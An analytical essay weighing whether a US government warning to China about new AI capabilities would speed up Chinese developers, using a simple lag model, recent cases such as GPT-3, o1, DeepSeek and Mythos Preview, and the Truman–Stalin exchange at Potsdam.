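A simple model shows how a warning's effect would differ in each case. Suppose that hearing the news cuts the rival's remaining time by a fixed share *q*, because the rival drops dead ends or adds people. If the rival had *T* months left when the announcement came, it finishes (1 − *q*)*T* months after the announcement, which is the lag an observer sees. If a warning had reached it *d* months before the announcement, it would have finished *qd* months sooner.

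The observed lag alone doesn't show how much time an earlier warning would have saved a rival. For example, a rival might match a capability 4 months after its announcement, and a warning might have been sent 2 months before it. If the rival had 5 months of work left at the announcement, the news cut its time by 20%, and the warning would have saved it 0.4 months, or about 12 days. If it had 20 months left, the news cut its time by 80%, and the warning would have saved it 1.6 months.

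Three pieces of evidence support the first reading. GPT-5.5 finished AISI's simulated attack about a month after Claude Mythos Preview did, too soon for OpenAI to have built the model in response. DeepSeek published the training algorithm behind R1 seven months before o1 appeared. DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before OpenAI published GPT-3.

Google's case supports the second reading. The company had the means to build a model like GPT-3 but seems not to have thought it worth the money until someone else built one. Before o1, nobody had publicly shown a large gain from reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, and at least some of DeepSeek's encouraging experiments seem to date from after o1 was announced. People in the Chinese industry also credited OpenAI with setting the direction.

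The evidence on the two sides mostly concerns different kinds of advance. When developers are all making models larger, training them longer and giving them harder tasks, each can guess what comes next and learns little from the leader's announcements. GPT-3 and o1, by contrast, changed what other people thought worth trying. Dangerous skills that emerge as general models improve, as cyber skills seem to have done, are advances of the first kind, so a government warning about one probably tells a leading Chinese developer little. A warning about a skill that came from a new training idea would be riskier, and the officials writing it might not know which kind of advance they were dealing with.

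### When the warning arrives

After a public release, rivals can use the model and don't need a government to tell them it exists. An official warning could still draw attention to it, but specialists now react to such news within hours. A warning could also reveal capabilities that customers can't see, because companies often train the public version of a model to refuse dangerous requests. If government testers have tried the model without those safeguards, their results would be new to rivals even weeks after the release.

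In the middle case, rivals have a public hint about a system but not the system itself. OpenAI's scaling-law paper of January 2020 hinted at GPT-3. Reuters reported in July 2024, two months before o1, that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry. The hint about Mythos Preview was stronger, because Anthropic announced the model, though it did not open it to the general public. Rivals give a hint less weight the more they doubt it, and an official warning may settle the doubt. The scaling-law paper did not persuade Google but GPT-3 did, which suggests that confirmation can be worth more than the first hint. But a company can also confirm a hint without any government's help, and AISI's published test of Mythos Preview confirmed the model's cyber skills.

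If a government issues a warning before any public sign of a capability, everything in it may be new to rivals. Leading companies keep finished models secret for months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and DeepMind with Gopher. A rival might still hear of such a model through spies or from staff who change jobs.

A government can only warn a rival about a model it knows about. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring the large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Without such rules, Washington may learn what a company can do at about the same time as everyone else, so its warning would reveal nothing new. If the rules also covered capabilities, Washington could warn earlier, and the earlier the warning, the more it can help a rival.

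### A limit on what an early warning can give away

If an early warning contains no more information than the later announcement, it can bring a rival's system forward by at most the time between the two. The rival could respond to the announcement in the same way as it would have responded to the warning, and by then chips will normally be no more expensive and published methods no worse.

The warning also can't gain the rival more time than the news itself could save the rival. If *d* is the time between warning and announcement and *S* is the time the news could save, the gain is at most the smaller of *d* and *S*.

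Suppose a government warns a rival 30 days before a company announces a new AI capability, and the news saves the rival six months, as Cottier estimated for GPT-3. The warning accounts for at most 30 days of that, because the rival would have heard the announcement anyway.

The table shows the limit for other intervals, using Cottier's estimate of the value of the news and the two ends of his interval for that estimate. All figures are in months.

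| Time from warning to announcement | News worth 1 month | News worth 6 months | News worth 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 month | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 months | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 months | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| No announcement ever | 1 | 6 | 18 |

Nobody knows the value of the news, but it hardly affects the result when the interval is short. It determines the result when the capability would otherwise have stayed secret for a year or more. The rows for those longer intervals are also the least exact, because Cottier's figure is for news that arrived when OpenAI published GPT-3, and earlier news could have been worth somewhat more.

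The fixed-share model gives a lower estimate than the limit, which is a maximum. On Cottier's figures, DeepMind had 13 months of work left in May 2020 and did it in 7, so the news removed 46% of the work. Under this model, a private warning 30 days earlier would have gained DeepMind about 14 days, or 4 and 22 days at the ends of Cottier's interval. Google took 18 months instead of 24, so its share was 25% and its gain would have been about a week. These numbers have all the weaknesses of Cottier's estimate, and there is no particular reason why news should remove a fixed share of the work, but they show how far below the limit a typical gain might fall.

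One way the assumptions can fail is that a warning may reveal more than the announcement ever does. A 2024 warning that identified which of the known training methods had worked could have spared DeepSeek its failed experiments with tree search and process reward models. The 30 days would then be irrelevant, because OpenAI's announcement never supplied that information.

A rival may also ignore the public news but act on the official warning. If there is a 10% chance of that, and the rival then gains the full six months, the average limit on the time it gains from a warning sent one month early rises from 1 month to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 months. At a 50% chance, the limit is 3.5 months. The danger depends more on whether the warning reaches a rival that would otherwise not have acted than on what the warning contains.

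Finally, 30 days' notice could save a rival much more than 30 days if it lets the rival do something it couldn't do later. The US rule on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November 2026. A Chinese developer warned in October could have rushed a training run through before then, while one that waited for a December announcement would have needed a licence.

A government worried about helping a rival copy the capability can send the warning closer to the announcement, but the rival then has less time to prepare. If the capability is breaking into hospital networks, a month's notice lets the rival's engineers start on a copy, and its hospitals start patching, a month earlier.

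### Reasons it might add more

An official message may be more believable than a press release. Companies exaggerate, and a state risks more of its reputation if its private warning turns out to be false. This would matter a lot among allies.

A warning is weaker between Washington and Beijing, because each side has openly given reasons for wanting the other to slow down. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. Before the September summit, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators were attributing American interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Chinese officials who believe that may see a warning as another sign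 of fear, and accept that the capability exists but doubt that it is dangerous.

A warning may add urgency even when it adds no knowledge, and the same perception makes this objection harder to answer. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, argued at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that America is ahead in AI but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. Bessent put the stronger Chinese models at about 80 to 90% of American ones, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *美財長：中國AI模型Kimi蒸餾洩漏解放軍武器計畫*. That percentage is hard to convert into a lag in months, but a leader who hears it may well think the race winnable. A state that thinks so has more reason than one that has given up to respond to bad news by spending more. Race models support the same conclusion when the two sides are close and a small lead matters a lot.

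How much urgency helps a rival depends on what is holding it back. If it is short of chips, urgency alone won't produce them, and Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in building its own. Moonshot and Z.ai seem to have been limited more by access to computing power in late 2026 than by willingness to build. But a state, unlike a company, can take chips from several developers, or from other uses, and give them to one project. If a warning prompted that decision, it could speed up the project a great deal without revealing anything technical.

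Rivals can also learn from a prompt warning roughly when a capability appeared. A company's announcement is a weaker guide because the company chooses when to make it. After several rounds of warnings, rivals can learn from silence too. If a government has promised to warn whenever a system crosses an agreed threshold, a rival that hears nothing for six months may conclude that no system has crossed it. The rival can then judge how far behind it is.

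States have drawn conclusions from silence before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb in secret and that the Soviet Union should do the same.

A government can make the timing less clear by warning that systems *may* reach a capability within a year or so. The rival learns less from such a forecast, but also has less reason to act. Warning at fixed meetings instead of at once would leave the rival unsure of the date by a few months, but would delay the warning somewhat.

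The last reason is that a government warning goes to officials, who may know much less than engineers at companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot. The lags describe companies, and the argument that rivals already know is about their engineers. In October Bessent said his Chinese counterparts "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. He thought they had come to realize this over the previous 60 days, 聯合新聞網 reports. He linked the change partly to Moonshot's assistant Kimi, which he said had sent data to Anthropic that sometimes included Chinese military weapons plans.

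If he was right, Chinese officials learned something important about a Chinese company's product after it had been in public use for some time. They might then learn a lot from a message about an American model, even though China's best engineers had expected that model for months.

Bessent gave no evidence of what the officials had known, which an American treasury secretary isn't well placed to know. He also had reason to present the talks as an American success in alerting them. Beijing was clearly already thinking about other AI risks. The News International mentions an earlier warning by China's spy chief that people could use AI to threaten political and ideological stability. So officials may have been worried about AI's effect on information control while paying less attention to its use in computer attacks.

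Even if the remark is accurate, it doesn't settle whether a warning would do harm. An official who learns that a capability is real may fund a copy, or may order companies to secure the models they have, which is what the sender hopes for. A warning would prompt neither response if officials learned nothing from it, so it has to give them new information to be useful, and that information is also what makes it risky.

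### Truman's words to Stalin

In one famous case, a leader told a rival about a dangerous new technology before the public knew. On 24 July 1945, after a session of the Potsdam conference outside Berlin, President Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had "a new weapon of unusual destructive force", as he put it in his memoirs. He did not say it was atomic. American scientists had tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico eight days earlier. By Truman's account, Stalin showed no special interest and said he hoped America would make good use of it against Japan.

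Stalin already knew about the atomic bomb project. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, had passed on detailed information about the bomb, and since 1943 the Soviet Union had run a modest programme of its own under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Churchill, who watched the conversation from a few yards away, was certain that Stalin did not grasp the significance of what he was told. The sender of a warning may badly misjudge how much the recipient already knows, even when watching the recipient's reaction.

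The Soviet marshal Georgy Zhukov, who was also at Potsdam, recalled that Stalin told his foreign minister, Molotov, about the remark that evening. Molotov thought the Americans were raising their demands. Stalin answered that he would have to tell Kurchatov to speed things up. If that is true, a warning that told Stalin almost nothing new still made him hurry. But Zhukov's memoirs came out in 1969, under Soviet censorship, and a story in which Stalin sees through the Americans at once suited Zhukov's purposes.

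The United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, 13 days after Truman spoke to Stalin, and Truman announced publicly what it was. He had told Stalin less than that, so by the limit worked out above, his remark could have brought the Soviet bomb forward by at most 13 days, provided that Stalin would have reacted at least as strongly to Hiroshima as to the remark.

Stalin seems to have reacted much more strongly to Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945 the Soviet leadership set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, the longtime head of the secret police, to run the bomb project with sweeping powers. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), argues that Soviet leaders did not grasp the bomb's political importance until Hiroshima, despite years of reports from their spies. They had very good evidence that a bomb could be built but had not acted on it in proportion,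 much as Google had read about scaling before GPT-3 and held back. Truman's private remark to Stalin could not have the same effect as the public demonstration.

The Soviet Union was also short of uranium and had to build an industry to process it, so despite the urgency and Beria's powers, its first test came in August 1949, four years after Potsdam. The stolen designs mattered more than the news. Holloway reports estimates that without intelligence about the American bomb, the Soviet Union would have had its own by 1951 or 1952. By those estimates, spying saved two years or more, compared with 13 days at most for Truman's remark.

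Potsdam is a poor guide to how much a warning would tell a rival that has heard nothing, because Stalin was already unusually well informed. Truman also spoke to him less than two weeks before the atomic bomb became public. Telling a leader without spies about the bomb in 1943 would have been a far better test of how much an official warning can reveal, but nobody did.
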